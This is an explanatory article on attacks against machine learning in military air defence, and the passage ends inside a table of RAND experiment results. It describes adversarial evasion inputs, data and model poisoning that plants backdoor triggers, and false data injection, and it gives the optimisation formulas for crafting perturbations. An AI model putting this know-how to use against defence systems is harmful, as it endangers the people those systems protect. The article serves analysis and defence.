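# Cyberattack and data manipulation against AI in military air defence systems

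## How air defence works and where machine learning enters it

An air defence system consists of the sensors, command posts and weapons that detect, identify and engage aircraft, missiles and drones. Computers have done part of this work since the 1950s, and most of the software follows rules that engineers wrote, such as marking an object as suspect if it flies above a certain speed and fails to answer a coded radio challenge. Machine learning derives the rule from examples instead. Engineers collect thousands of recordings, label what each one shows, and run an automatic procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output matches the labels. The resulting program, called a trained model, can do better than a written rule when the differences between objects are hard to put into words, but usually nobody can state exactly what rule it applies.

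Machine learning appeals to air defenders because it is fast. Russia now uses about 4,000 Geran-4 and Geran-5 attack drones a month, according to Linnemann (2026) in *CONTRA*, and a crew that had to study each one on a screen would soon fall behind. But relying on trained software gives the enemy something new to attack. The enemy can send signals crafted to mislead the model, tamper with the examples it learns from, or break into the network that carries the data. The harm depends on where the model sits in the system and what happens to its output.

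### From detection to interception

When a jet-powered drone crosses a border at low altitude and heads for a power station, air defence responds in a series of steps. The U.S. Army's (2020) field manual on air and missile defence lists them in order: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. Other services use different words for much the same steps. The manual describes functions without specifying software, so the sequence applies to a command post from 1990 as well as to one that uses a neural network.

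A radar detects a drone by sending out pulses and receiving their echoes, but hills, rain and birds also return echoes. Conventional software compares each echo with the background around it and reports a detection when the difference exceeds a set margin. It also uses the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that motion causes, to discard echoes from stationary objects. A small drone near the ground is hard to detect this way because its echo is weak and can look much like that of a large bird. A trained model scores how closely the whole pattern of echoes over time resembles the drone patterns in its training data. *Securing the Skies* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods against drones, describes a neural network from 2022 that used the Doppler traces of propellers to locate a drone to within about 9 centimetres, ten times a second. It beat five conventional radar methods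 by roughly 66 per cent in accuracy. Its data set contained only one type of drone, so the result shows what machine learning can extract from a radar echo but says little about how well it would work in a military radar searching a whole region.

A single detection gives only a point, so the system needs to build a track, which is a running estimate of one object's position, speed and identity. Conventional tracking software predicts where the object will be at the next radar sweep, then updates the track with a weighted average of the prediction and the new measurement. Its equations come from physics and statistics, not from training on examples. A machine-learning model can take over part of this job, such as predicting sharp turns or working out which new detection belongs to which existing track when two objects cross.

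A large defence has many sensors, and each may hold its own track of the same drone. Sensor fusion combines their data into one set of tracks. The US Army conceded in a 2020 manual that its units could mount "coordinated but not integrated" defences, in which one system engaged a target while the others monitored the result in case they had to follow up. The Army is addressing this with the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS). In *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires*, Williams (2026), technical director of the project office that manages IBCS, describes a network that combines data from a wide range of sensors into a single air picture and then picks the most effective weapon for each threat, whichever sensor found it. Polish forces already have IBCS in service and the United States is introducing it, according to Shephard's *Northrop Grumman pushing ahead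 with smaller Integrated Battle Command System*.

This description does not show that IBCS is an AI system. Williams never mentions AI or machine learning, and nothing he describes requires it. Software can merge the measurements of two radars using geometry, synchronised clocks and probability theory, all of which predate modern neural networks. Machine learning can also be used to merge sensor data. Dong and colleagues list a neural network that combined camera and radar data to find partly hidden drones. About 93 per cent of its detections were correct, and it found about 84 per cent of the drones present. The distinction may not matter much to an attacker, since an air defence network that relies on its sensors is vulnerable to false data with or without a trained model.

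The drone now has a track, and the crew needs to know what it is. The Army defines identification as determining whether an unknown contact is friendly or hostile. It includes two narrower tasks in this step, classification, which establishes the type of object, such as a cruise missile, and discrimination, which separates real targets from decoys. Conventional software relies on the coded radio challenge, on filed flight plans and air corridors, and on speed and altitude, which it checks against criteria that commanders agreed beforehand. A classifier, which is a trained model that assigns an input such as a radar return to a category, uses the signal itself. Identification suits machine learning better than any other step, because nobody can write a rule that separates every bird from every small drone, but labelled recordings of both are easy to collect. Errors at this step also do the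 most harm, since a drone labelled friendly flies on to the power station and a crew may shoot down an airliner labelled hostile.

The next step is threat evaluation, which estimates what the object is aiming at, and where and when it will strike. Conventional software projects the track forward, calculates the time of arrival and checks the result against a list of sites that commanders have ranked by importance. Weapons assignment then pairs the threat with a launcher and, where needed, a sensor to guide the missile. It aims to engage every threat without accidentally sending two missiles where one would do. Both steps rely on arithmetic and optimisation, which work well for small raids. A trained model could instead estimate the target from how similar objects behaved in the past, or learn how to allocate missiles from many simulated battles. Learning from simulated battles in this way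 is called reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. Dong and colleagues place it among the emerging techniques for drone defence. An error at this stage is hard to notice, because every track on the screen may be correct while the order of priority is wrong.

Commanders hold the authority to fire, but the Army wants them to delegate it to the lowest level possible. The person who decides may therefore be close to the launcher, have little time and rely on what the screen shows.

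Engagement runs from launch to impact. Some missiles, like the shoulder-launched Stinger, guide themselves after launch, while a Patriot missile may need support from its ground radar in flight. Conventional guidance software computes a meeting point and steers the missile towards it using fixed control laws. A trained model can help the missile's own sensor distinguish the target from clutter or decoys in the last seconds. The system must then assess the result. In what the Army calls shoot-look-shoot, the crew fires once, checks whether the target survived, and fires again if time permits. A conventional program checks whether the target's track stops, breaks apart or falls, whereas a trained model would classify the debris pattern. A false report of a hit lets the target through, while a false report of a miss leads the crew to waste a missile, which is what an enemy attacking in large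 numbers wants.

### Documented uses and advertised ones

Trained models could do all these jobs, but they may not do them in service. Militaries publish little about the software in their air defences, and much of the public information comes from companies marketing their products.

The best-documented use of machine learning is in development work, far from the launcher. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US military, built software to characterise hundreds of missile threats from sensor data gathered in conflicts such as the one in the Middle East. It used the same data to develop a model of how missiles appear on radar, which obeys the physics of radar reflection and covers a broad range of forms that a threat might take. Users can generate large sets of artificial radar signatures with the model to train and test classifiers. The laboratory has passed this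 package to the Missile Defense Agency, the Pentagon body responsible for missile defence, and to industry partners. This is good evidence that developers of American missile defences have a tool for training classifiers. However, the laboratory describes the benefit of the resulting algorithms in the future tense, and its account does not establish that any fielded system runs one. The laboratory also assesses whether interceptors destroyed their targets, but it does not attribute that work to machine learning.

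Lockheed Martin (2025) makes a much bolder claim about the PAC-3, an interceptor it manufactures that Patriot batteries fire and that destroys its target by colliding with it. The company states that every PAC-3 ever fielded has contained "an embedded AI software component", but does not explain what the component does or whether engineers trained it on data. The first of these missiles reached the US Army in the early 2000s, when engineers used the term "artificial intelligence" for hand-written expert rules and search methods as well as for neural networks, so the claim could be true of a missile with no trained model. The company also states that the current version, the PAC-3 MSE, "will be able to adapt" to a threat's behaviour while the threat is still in the air. This statement about the future is evidence of where the company is investing, but it is close to worthless as evidence about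 the missiles now in their launchers.

The most ambitious claims are for Contra, an air defence system that the German company Helsing presented in Berlin on 26 October 2026. Drawing on the company's presentation, Safronov (2026) reports in *Helsing Developed the Contra Autonomous AI-Controlled Air Defense System* that Contra merges data from radar, optical, infrared and acoustic sensors into one air picture and decides on interceptions autonomously, with human oversight, against hundreds or thousands of targets at once. It runs on Altra, Helsing's platform for command and control (the people, software and links that turn sensor data into decisions and orders). Linnemann adds that the system can assign new targets when attackers change their approach, and that interceptors can turn round and try again after a miss. Helsing puts the price at under $100,000 per shot, Sprenger (2026) reports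 in *Helsing unveils interceptor missiles designed to chase Russia’s fast-flying Geran drones*.

It is less clear how much of this exists. Safronov reports that Helsing has signed a contract to supply Contra and that both of its new interceptors are undergoing testing. Linnemann, writing the same day, reported that test flights of the jet-powered AD-1 were due in the following weeks and that the rocket-powered AD-2 was in development. By both accounts, Contra was on offer but had no combat record. The label "AI-controlled" leaves unclear which of its functions depend on trained models. "Human oversight" could mean that a person approves each shot or that a person watches and can call a halt, which is a very different safeguard. If the design works as Helsing describes, software will handle each object from detection to interception, with few points at which a person has to reassess it, so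 an early error could go uncorrected through to launch.

### How a classifier is trained and why it fails

Most attacks on AI in air defence depend on one property of trained models, which results from how they are trained. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, divides a model's life into a training stage and a deployment stage. In the training stage, engineers collect examples and label each one, for instance as a drone, bird or helicopter. Each radar return is represented as a list of numbers, such as the strength of the echo at different frequencies and moments, and the model uses that list to guess the label. A formula called the loss function measures how far the guess is from the correct label, and the training procedure shifts the model's internal numbers, called parameters,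 slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times.

Write x₁ to xₙ for the examples, y₁ to yₙ for their labels, f for the model and θ for its parameters. Training then looks for the θ that makes the average loss as small as possible:

(1/n) · Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Engineers check the result on examples that they held back, and then put the model to work on new inputs that carry no label.

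Every term in that sum refers to an example in the collection, so the sum does not constrain what the model does with other kinds of input. Training divides the range of possible radar returns into regions, one for each category. The boundaries are sensible where there are many examples and arbitrary elsewhere, but every possible return still falls into some region. An ordinary classifier will therefore assign a drone of an unfamiliar shape to one of its existing categories, sometimes with a high score, unless engineers add a separate check that allows the answer "none of these".

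Published scores can hide this. Dong and colleagues trace a series of classifiers that all used DroneRF, a public collection of radio signals from three types of drone. An early one, from 2019, was 99.7 per cent accurate at telling whether a drone was present, but only 46.8 per cent accurate when it had to choose among ten categories that included drone type and flight mode. By 2023 another team had raised the ten-category figure to 99.5 per cent. That is real progress, but it was measured on the same recordings of the same three types, so it doesn't show how the classifier would handle a fourth. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a camera-based detector in the same survey scored 0.97 on one collection of drone videos, 0.68 on another and 0.50 on a third, which contains birds that resemble drones. Some of the drop surely reflects harder footage rather than unfamiliarity, but a buyer who saw only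 the first score would have been badly misled.

War makes the problem worse because the enemy chooses the inputs. Dong and colleagues found that scenes with jamming or stealthy drones remain rare in public data sets, and that tests with more than fifty drones at once are uncommon. Models trained on public data therefore have the fewest examples of the conditions an attacker would try to create. Military collections may be better, and Lincoln Laboratory's artificial signatures address this gap by supplying forms of a threat that no radar has yet recorded. But these signatures include only the variations their designers thought of, so an enemy could still build something the training data doesn't cover.

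### Three routes of attack

Odd weather or a new type of aircraft can produce an unfamiliar input by accident. An attacker tries to cause the error on purpose and can use three routes: the sensor, the training data or model, and the network.

An attacker can target the sensor by changing what reaches the antenna or camera, without touching the defender's computers. Jammers and decoys have done this for as long as radar has existed. Machine learning makes systems vulnerable to adversarial inputs as well, which are signals or objects designed to make a trained model give the wrong answer. Vassilev and colleagues call this method evasion. The altered input stays close to the original by some measure, so a human might not notice the change, but it crosses one of the model's decision boundaries. Researchers can attack digitally, by editing the data inside a computer, or physically, by altering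 what the sensor receives. This difference matters a great deal when judging the evidence, because a digital attack can set each number in a recording to any value it needs, while a physical attack must still work despite distance, noise and the motion of the target.

An attack through training happens earlier, perhaps years before the drone crosses the border. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with training data so that the model learns something false. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish this from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model and its parameters directly, for example as a supplier who inserts malicious code. Either method can produce a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model err only when a chosen trigger is present. Without the trigger, the model may pass every test its buyer runs. A backdoor planted through the data requires more from the attacker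 than other forms of poisoning, since someone has to corrupt the training examples and later present the trigger to the sensor in the field. Shared training data deserves particular care, because a fault in one package of signatures can affect the classifiers of every developer who uses it.

Attackers who take the network route break into the computers and links that carry tracks and orders. Once inside, they can delete or delay tracks, or shut down a command post. They can also attempt false data injection, inserting fabricated measurements or tracks into a system that trusts its sources. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity, but note that many AI systems are vulnerable both to these and to attacks on the machine learning itself. An intruder who injects a false track needs no flaw in the classifier, because even a perfect one will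 give a useless answer about a drone that does not exist. IBCS faces this danger whatever software merges its data. A break-in can also make the other attacks possible, since an intruder who reaches the stored training data can poison it, and one who copies the model can study it.

The first two routes depend heavily on how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its design and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a range of gray-box attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters. They explain that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case, and they regard black-box attacks as the most practical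 because these use only the interfaces open to ordinary users.

That last point applies more to an online image service than to a missile battery, because an enemy can't normally submit thousands of radar returns to the battery's classifier and read the results. The enemy can fly drones past the battery and watch whether it fires, but this is slow and expensive, and the outcome depends on the crew's judgement as much as on the model. Captured equipment or stolen files would immediately move the attacker towards the white-box case.

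## Three views of how serious the danger is

Almost nobody who writes on this subject denies that an enemy can fool a trained model, but people disagree about how much this matters to a commander who must also worry about jamming, decoys, stolen passwords and large numbers of drones. Some analysts believe that AI gives attackers a way in that older air defences did not. Others accept that the weakness exists but expect a sensible enemy to choose a cheaper method. Many of the officials and engineers who build these systems think that fast missiles and mass drone attacks already make AI necessary, and that the remaining task is to make it safe enough to use.

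### AI gives attackers a new way in

*Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus Comiter's 2019 report for Harvard's Belfer Center, is still the fullest case for alarm. Comiter argues that ordinary hacking usually exploits a mistake, such as a gap in the code, that a programmer can correct once it is found. An attack on a trained model exploits the way the model learned. The model learns from a finite set of examples, but an attacker can keep inventing new variations. Engineers could make no mistakes, use clean data and a secure computer, and still field a model that an enemy can fool.

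Comiter writes that nobody can patch these weaknesses. Engineers can retrain a model on an input that fooled it, and it will probably handle that input better afterwards. But the attacker can look for another input that fools it, and nobody can say how many are left because nobody fully understands what a large neural network has learned.

Comiter's historical example is the phantom army of 1944. The Allies put General George Patton at the head of a force with hundreds of inflatable tanks, placed across the Channel from Calais. German analysts, who recognised tanks by their shape in aerial photographs, reported preparations for an invasion. Comiter sees the same weakness in trained models but thinks they are easier to fool. A person will mistake a balloon for a tank only if it looks like one, whereas a model has learned only that certain patterns go with the label "tank", so a few marks that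 supply or break those patterns may be enough. The equivalent in air defence would be a classifier mistaking a drone for a bird when an experienced radar operator never would.

The danger grows when many sites share a model. Labelled military recordings are rare and expensive, so armed forces have good reason to reuse them, and Comiter warns that this creates a single point of failure. Someone who steals the data can train a substitute model, work out what fools it, and try the same attack on the original, since such attacks often carry over between models. Tampering with the data can damage every model later trained on it. Variety gave older air defences some protection, because a trick that worked on one manufacturer's radar might fail on another's. When many batteries run the same classifier, a trick that works on one may well work on all of them at once.

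An enemy could also get hold of the model on the battlefield. Armies want to run models on the equipment itself because they can't count on a fast link to a distant server, and Comiter expects the other side to capture some of that equipment routinely. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, extends the argument to commercial AI. He warns that adversaries don't need to break into the Pentagon's systems to extract the logic of the public models it relies on. This applies more to planning and analysis tools than to a missile battery's classifier, which outsiders can't freely query.

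The attack is also harder to notice than a bombed radar, because a corrupted data set looks much as it did before. Comiter points out that an enemy who breaks in only to study the training data may set off no alarm. The enemy may then save the attack for when it matters most, so years of good performance would prove little. INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, makes a similar point about poisoning: the user of an AI tool may never see the manipulated material, only its effects in an output that seems normal. An article in Small Wars Journal describes a hypothetical operation that compromises military planning, logistics and intelligence analysis together without triggering an intrusion alert.

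The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) urges the United States to poison the data behind its adversaries' military AI by covert action. This suggests that people close to the American military consider the attack workable, though a proposal doesn't show that it works. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that the spread of AI analysis makes data corruption a possible military strategy in its own right. They note that the US military used one such system, Maven, for targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting comparable tools. These tools are mostly aids to planning and targeting rather than air defences, but the incentive is the same, because an enemy gains more by corrupting an army's data when the army bases more decisions on it.

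In *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Saltini (2024) argues that attacking a model often takes less money and expertise than designing and training one. Small states and armed groups could therefore threaten a defence that they could never afford to build. She adds that measures that make a model more resilient frequently make it perform worse. She also worries that if an enemy deceives the surveillance systems that feed nuclear command, leaders could believe that an attack is imminent and respond to it. She wants armed forces to measure these vulnerabilities before they adopt AI, keep people in charge, and remain able to return to manual control.

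Few incidents support this case. Saltini's examples of Russian, Chinese and North Korean activity are espionage, election interference and theft, none of which requires a flaw in a trained model. Comiter relies on laboratory demonstrations, many of them involving cameras and road signs. Both might reply that a well-hidden attack would leave no incident to cite. That is a fair answer, but it means that the absence of known attacks can't count as evidence against their view, and a defence ministry with a limited budget needs some way to judge whether a hidden danger is real.

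### Enemies have cheaper and surer methods

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, accept much of the technical argument. They find it startling that tiny changes can mislead a model, and they admit that researchers have had little success in building robust models, which an outsider cannot easily force into error. But they argue that not everyone who uses a model needs a robust one, because attackers will usually take the easiest way to the result they want. For instance, someone could alter a hospital scan so that a diagnostic model wrongly reports cancer, but altering the patient's record would be far less work.

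Air defence has many short cuts of this kind. An intruder who can change what the classifier receives may well be able to delete the track instead. A jammer that blinds a radar works regardless of what software processes the radar's data, and a decoy that fools both the crew and the computer is more useful than one that fools only the computer. An enemy can also send more drones than the defender has interceptors, which requires neither deception nor knowledge of the model. Russia launches drones by the thousand.

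The evidence for conventional hacking is stronger than the evidence for attacks on models. General Michael Guetlein, who directs Golden Dome, the missile shield that the United States is building, said in January 2026 that hackers began attacking the defence industry on 20 July 2025, two days after he was confirmed in the post. The Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors* reports that the Pentagon responded by ordering the programme to "go silent". American planners also seem to see value in cyberattacks, since the February 2026 operation against Iran opened with space and cyber forces rather than aircraft, according to The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders*.

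Attacks on models are also less reliable than laboratory results suggest. Raff and colleagues cite a study in which attackers with full knowledge of the model succeeded every time, while those with imperfect knowledge in realistic settings succeeded in a third of cases or fewer. RAND, an American research organisation, has done the main experimental work on the military side, studying whether such attacks are feasible in operations. A success rate of one in three would be too low for an air force that needs a safe corridor for its pilots, but it might be enough for a commander who sends cheap drones by the hundred.

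Raff and colleagues also offer a way to calculate whether a robust model is worth having. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy that engineers give up to make it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Let cₙ be the cost of an ordinary error and cₐ the cost of an error that an attacker causes. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust one gets attacks wrong no more often than anything else. The expected cost per input is then

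ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: (1 − A + z)(cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the models perform equally well when z = A × p. For an ordinary model that is 95 per cent accurate and faces attacks in 1 per cent of cases, the robust version has to be at least 94.05 per cent accurate to be worth building. Robust models usually lose more than that 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so most companies should do without one. Training a robust model can also take from a hundred to more than a thousand times as much computation.

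The answer is sensitive to the assumptions. If an error caused by an attacker is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the robust model is the better choice under the same equations even if its accuracy falls to about 86.3 per cent. That ratio seems modest if an ordinary error wastes an interceptor and one caused by an attacker lets a missile reach a power station. The share of hostile inputs could also rise far above 1 per cent during a raid. A thousandfold increase in the cost of a $100,000 training run would bring it to $100 million, which would deter most companies but not a national missile defence programme. Raff and colleagues themselves say that robust models can be worthwhile when errors caused by an attacker are far more harmful than ordinary ones.

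They reviewed eight publicised attacks and concluded that ordinary security measures would have dealt with most of them. In one, criminals in China used stolen photographs and AI-generated video to pass a tax office's face recognition check, and took $77 million in fraudulent payments. A fingerprint check or a cryptographic key would have made that much harder without any change to the model. To prevent poisoning, they recommend digitally signing every training example and its label so that any later change can be detected. To counter crafted inputs, they suggest retraining the model often so that attacks soon become outdated, checking a random sample of its answers, and using hand-written rules alongside it.

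Several of these measures would suit an air defence battery. A simple rule could override the classifier and forbid the label "bird" for anything that flies faster than any bird. Random checks would be harder, since in wartime nobody may ever learn what a distant object was. Forecast International's *The AI Challenge* (2025), an analysis of Golden Dome, supports a similar design for different reasons. It argues that AI works best where the model has all the information it needs and mistakes are tolerable, and that a system that has to hit a missile shortly after launch meets neither condition. It concludes that AI should supply modules within a larger system that does not depend on them alone.

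However, Raff and colleagues wrote for companies, and they make an exception for governments, whose enemies are states with enough resources to try many methods at once. They found robust models most useful after a breach has exposed the model or its data, and where the attacker can take the product apart. Militaries face both situations, since their networks suffer breaches and the enemy captures their equipment. Raff and colleagues also expect that as an organisation improves its other security, an attack on the model will eventually become the easiest one left. Their paper makes a good case for careful system design in air defence, but it gives a defence ministry little reason to worry less about attacks on its models.

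### Speed and numbers leave no alternative

The people building Golden Dome rarely discuss whether to use AI. They describe a network of sensors, satellites and interceptors meant to protect the whole United States, and Air & Space Forces Magazine puts its expected cost at $175 billion over three years. Guetlein plans to demonstrate an initial capability by 2028. His first priority was a command and control "glue layer" to join existing systems, and six companies are developing it together. The first large tests focused on this software and on the links from sensors to weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

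The case for automation is that missile defence leaves very little time for decisions. A person or a machine must decide which interceptor should take which missile, which missiles to leave for a later layer of defence, and which apparent launches are decoys or debris. Gopalaswamy and Dant's *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (2026) points out that the system will have seconds to do this, too little time for a person to consider each shot. It quotes Guetlein, who said on 14 September 2026 that people could remain in full control in peacetime but that "more and more automation" would follow as the threat accelerated. His deputy, Marcia Holmes, had already listed automated command and control among the programme's aims in Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026).

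Contractors put it more strongly. Three spoke at an event that the trade publication SpaceNews held in August 2025 and reported in *Pentagon’s Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture* (2025). Patrick Biltgen of Booz Allen Hamilton called the human "the weak point in the loop" and said that some situations might require a "full auto mode". Rob Mitrevski of L3Harris Technologies said that AI would be critical for matching interceptors to targets very quickly, especially against hypersonic weapons, which are fast and follow difficult paths. Dan Knight of Arcfield argued that most of the necessary data already existed but was in the wrong places. In *Golden Dome will fail without software-defined warfare*, Frigm (2026) wrote that sensors, radars and interceptors were no longer enough and that software would give the decisive advantage.

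All four men worked for companies that sell technology or engineering to the Pentagon. Mitrevski's title was president of Golden Dome strategy and integration, and Frigm is chief engineer for space at the software company Applied Intuition. They know the engineering well, and Frigm helped to run the Pentagon's Space Development Agency before he joined industry. But their employers earn money if the government agrees with them. Guetlein and Holmes sell nothing, although they are responsible for a programme that depends on this technology.

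These speakers treat the risk as something engineers can reduce. Biltgen made his "full auto mode" conditional on proper verification and validation, the checks that a system meets its specification and does what its users need. He also said the government might have to train its own secret models, which would address part of Elbaum's worry about public ones. Frigm proposes to reach autonomy in stages. The same software would first support tests with real hardware and live firing, then suggest courses of action during real events, then help manage the battle, and only at the end run an "autonomous missile defense decision engine". Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome, but they consider the decision layer its hardest problem and think people describe it too little.

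Booz Allen also employed Raff and Farris when they warned that governments face a special risk from attacks on models. The two positions are compatible, since a firm can sell the automation and the security assessment together. But a verification programme that Biltgen would accept has to address the exception his colleagues made for governments.

In Ukraine, the argument rests less on hypersonic missiles than on the quantity of information that a long front produces. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the AI centre of Ukraine's defence ministry, predicted in June 2026 that AI would join separate military systems into one network and that Ukraine and Russia would be fighting a "war of operating systems" within three to five years. He told Reuters that the side with more data and a better understanding of it would have the advantage (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of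 warfare*). Tsvok does not sell weapons, though his job is to promote the use of AI in Ukraine's defence. He was also describing battlefield command in general, with software that makes recommendations to human commanders, rather than air defence in particular. His prediction fits Bresnick and Probasco's warning rather well, because if better data gives one side the advantage, each side has a strong reason to corrupt the other's data.

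Volkov, Brechka and colleagues (2026) at the Kharkiv air force university in Ukraine give the most specific figures. In *Review and Simulation-Based Analysis of Artificial Intelligence for Detection and Response*, they simulated an air defence that used AI to identify targets, assign weapons and coordinate jamming with cyber defence. Their image classifier was 92.8 per cent accurate on average, and the system took 2.1 seconds from detecting a target to passing its coordinates to a weapon. They report that central control with AI raised the probability of a successful interception by 12 to 15 per cent compared with traditional command arrangements. In 15 of 18 simulated attacks on installations such as power facilities and logistics hubs, the system recognised the preparations in time and stopped the attacker from reaching the target.

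All of this took place on a computer, and Volkov and colleagues state that they did no combat testing. Their abstract also doesn't specify whether the gain of 12 to 15 per cent is relative or in percentage points. If the old system stopped 60 of every 100 threats, a relative gain would raise that to between 67 and 69, while a gain in percentage points would raise it to between 72 and 75. They trained the image models on artificial data and two public collections, the larger of which consists of aerial photographs. Aircraft look quite different in photographs taken from above than they do to an air defence sensor pointing up at the sky. Fog and rain alone cut the classifier's accuracy from 94.3 to 86.7 per cent, and retraining brought the average back to 91.5.

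The simulation did include an active enemy. One scenario combined a small drone with a flood of requests to the command post's network, and another combined a drone with false satellite navigation signals. Both scenarios attack the model's surroundings, and a signal designed to mislead the classifier itself would need a separate test. The system also learned from each attack, and five rounds of retraining reduced false positives by 16.4 per cent. Retraining is useful against an enemy who keeps changing tactics, but an enemy who knows about it could fly some missions only to influence what the model learns. Comiter warned in 2019 that an adversary could corrupt a data set in this way, by changing its behaviour while the defender collects the data. Volkov and colleagues themselves list hacking and dependence on accurate data among the main risks of AI in air defence.

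The need for speed is real, but it is a more direct argument for automation than for machine learning. Conventional software can already rank threats and assign launchers faster than any crew. Guetlein spoke of automation, and Biltgen's "full auto mode" does not require a neural network. The argument for trained models is stronger for identification, which is also where a crafted input would do the most damage. A defender who takes the necessity argument seriously should therefore ask whether each function needs a trained model or only fast conventional software.

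### Where the views part

Six questions separate these positions, and most of them are open to evidence.

1. Can a crafted signal or object fool a classifier in the field? Comiter's warning loses much of its force if attacks that work on stored images fail against a moving target at long range. If they survive those conditions, an enemy no longer has such good reason to prefer jamming.

2. Can an attacker corrupt the training data or the model? INSS calls poisoning a major strategic vulnerability, while Raff and colleagues rate most forms of it as unrealistic for companies. Much depends on who collects, labels and stores military recordings, and on whether anyone would notice a change.

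3. Does AI make air defence networks easier to break into? Saltini believes that it creates new points of entry. A sceptic would answer that capable intruders get into military networks anyway and can do plenty of harm there without touching a model.

4. Does combining sensors stop false data or spread it? A design that does not rely on one model assumes that some other source will contradict a false report. Saltini fears the reverse, that a closely connected force will pass the error along until it brings down one system after another.

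5. Can operators catch a false picture in time? Saltini wants people who can take back control when something looks wrong. Biltgen considers those same people too slow.

6. How far can testing, procurement rules and fallback modes (ways of operating without the AI component) reduce the risk? Golden Dome's contractors depend on verification to make autonomy acceptable, but Comiter doubts that anyone can reliably tell whether a neural network has been compromised.

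## Can a crafted signal or object fool a classifier in the field?

Researchers can fool most unprotected classifiers by editing the input on a computer. An enemy who wants to get a drone past an air defence radar has to cause the same error with something that flies, reflects or transmits, and the evidence that this works is much weaker. The best evidence comes from tests with overhead cameras pointed at cars and with radio receivers in an office. For radar, the published results come almost entirely from simulations and stored recordings.

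### The mathematics of an adversarial input

Training adjusts a model's parameters θ to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large. Let x be a radar return, y its correct label and δ the change that the attacker adds. One version of the problem asks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f_θ(x + δ) ≠ y

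Here ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, for instance the largest alteration to any single number in the return. Most experimenters fix a limit ε instead and look for the most damaging change within it:

maximise L(f_θ(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit represents the attacker's constraints, such as transmitter power or the need to escape notice. An attacker who has a copy of the model can solve this with the same calculus that engineers use in training. The gradient of the loss shows whether raising or lowering each number in the input increases the error. The attacker changes each number slightly in the direction that increases the error, then recalculates and repeats. Unlike a backdoor trigger, this attack requires no tampering with the training data.

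A simple classifier that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results helps explain why small changes are enough. If its input is a radar picture of 128 by 128 points with two numbers at each point, it adds up 32,768 terms. Random noise pushes some terms up and others down, so most of its effect cancels, whereas a crafted change pushes every term the same way. If the weights are of equal size, the crafted change moves the total about 181 times (the square root of 32,768) as far as typical noise of the same strength. Real networks are more complicated, but the arithmetic explains how a classifier that copes well with random noise can fail against a much weaker crafted signal.

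### From a stored image to a real sensor

A physical attack has to survive distance, weather and the receiver's own processing. Write T for one combination of these conditions. The attacker does not know in advance which combination will apply, and so looks for a change that does well on average across many of them:

maximise E_T[L(f_θ(T(x + δ)), y)] subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Researchers call this expectation over transformation. It makes an attack more robust, but a change that has to work across a range of conditions is weaker than one fitted to a single case.

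Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured how much an attack weakens when one pattern has to work on every vehicle and be printable. They simulated aerial images of vehicles and calculated roof patterns to stop a model from picking out the vehicles. When they fitted a separate pattern to each of 24 images, the attack succeeded on all 24. A single pattern for every vehicle succeeded on 58 per cent of the same images, and a printable version succeeded on 42 per cent.

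Distance reduced the pattern's success more than printing did. The camera blurs fine detail as it climbs, and simulated success fell from 69 per cent at 19 to 30 metres to 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. Success also depended on the camera's angle, falling from 29 per cent within ten degrees of straight overhead to zero beyond sixty degrees.

Matched filtering in the radar receiver is another obstacle. It compares incoming signals with a copy of the transmitted pulse, which concentrates genuine echoes and spreads out most other signals. A crafted signal may disappear into the background, or raise the background enough to be noticed. The attacker also can't choose when the receiver starts recording, so a signal that works only at one exact moment is of little use.

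### RAND's experiments of 2022

The fullest public attempt to judge these attacks by military standards is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022). In its scenario, an American force searches for a valuable enemy asset using airborne cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. These produce far more data than analysts can look at, so software does the first search, and the enemy tries to hide the asset from it. The researchers concluded that such attacks pose less risk to the Pentagon than the academic literature implies.

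Their first experiment tested how much an attacker needs to know. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 tiny colour pictures of ten kinds of object, such as ships, trucks and dogs. The network labelled 73 per cent of new pictures correctly. They then simulated five attackers by digitally altering the pixels of each picture.

| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
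|---|---|
| An exact copy of the model | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

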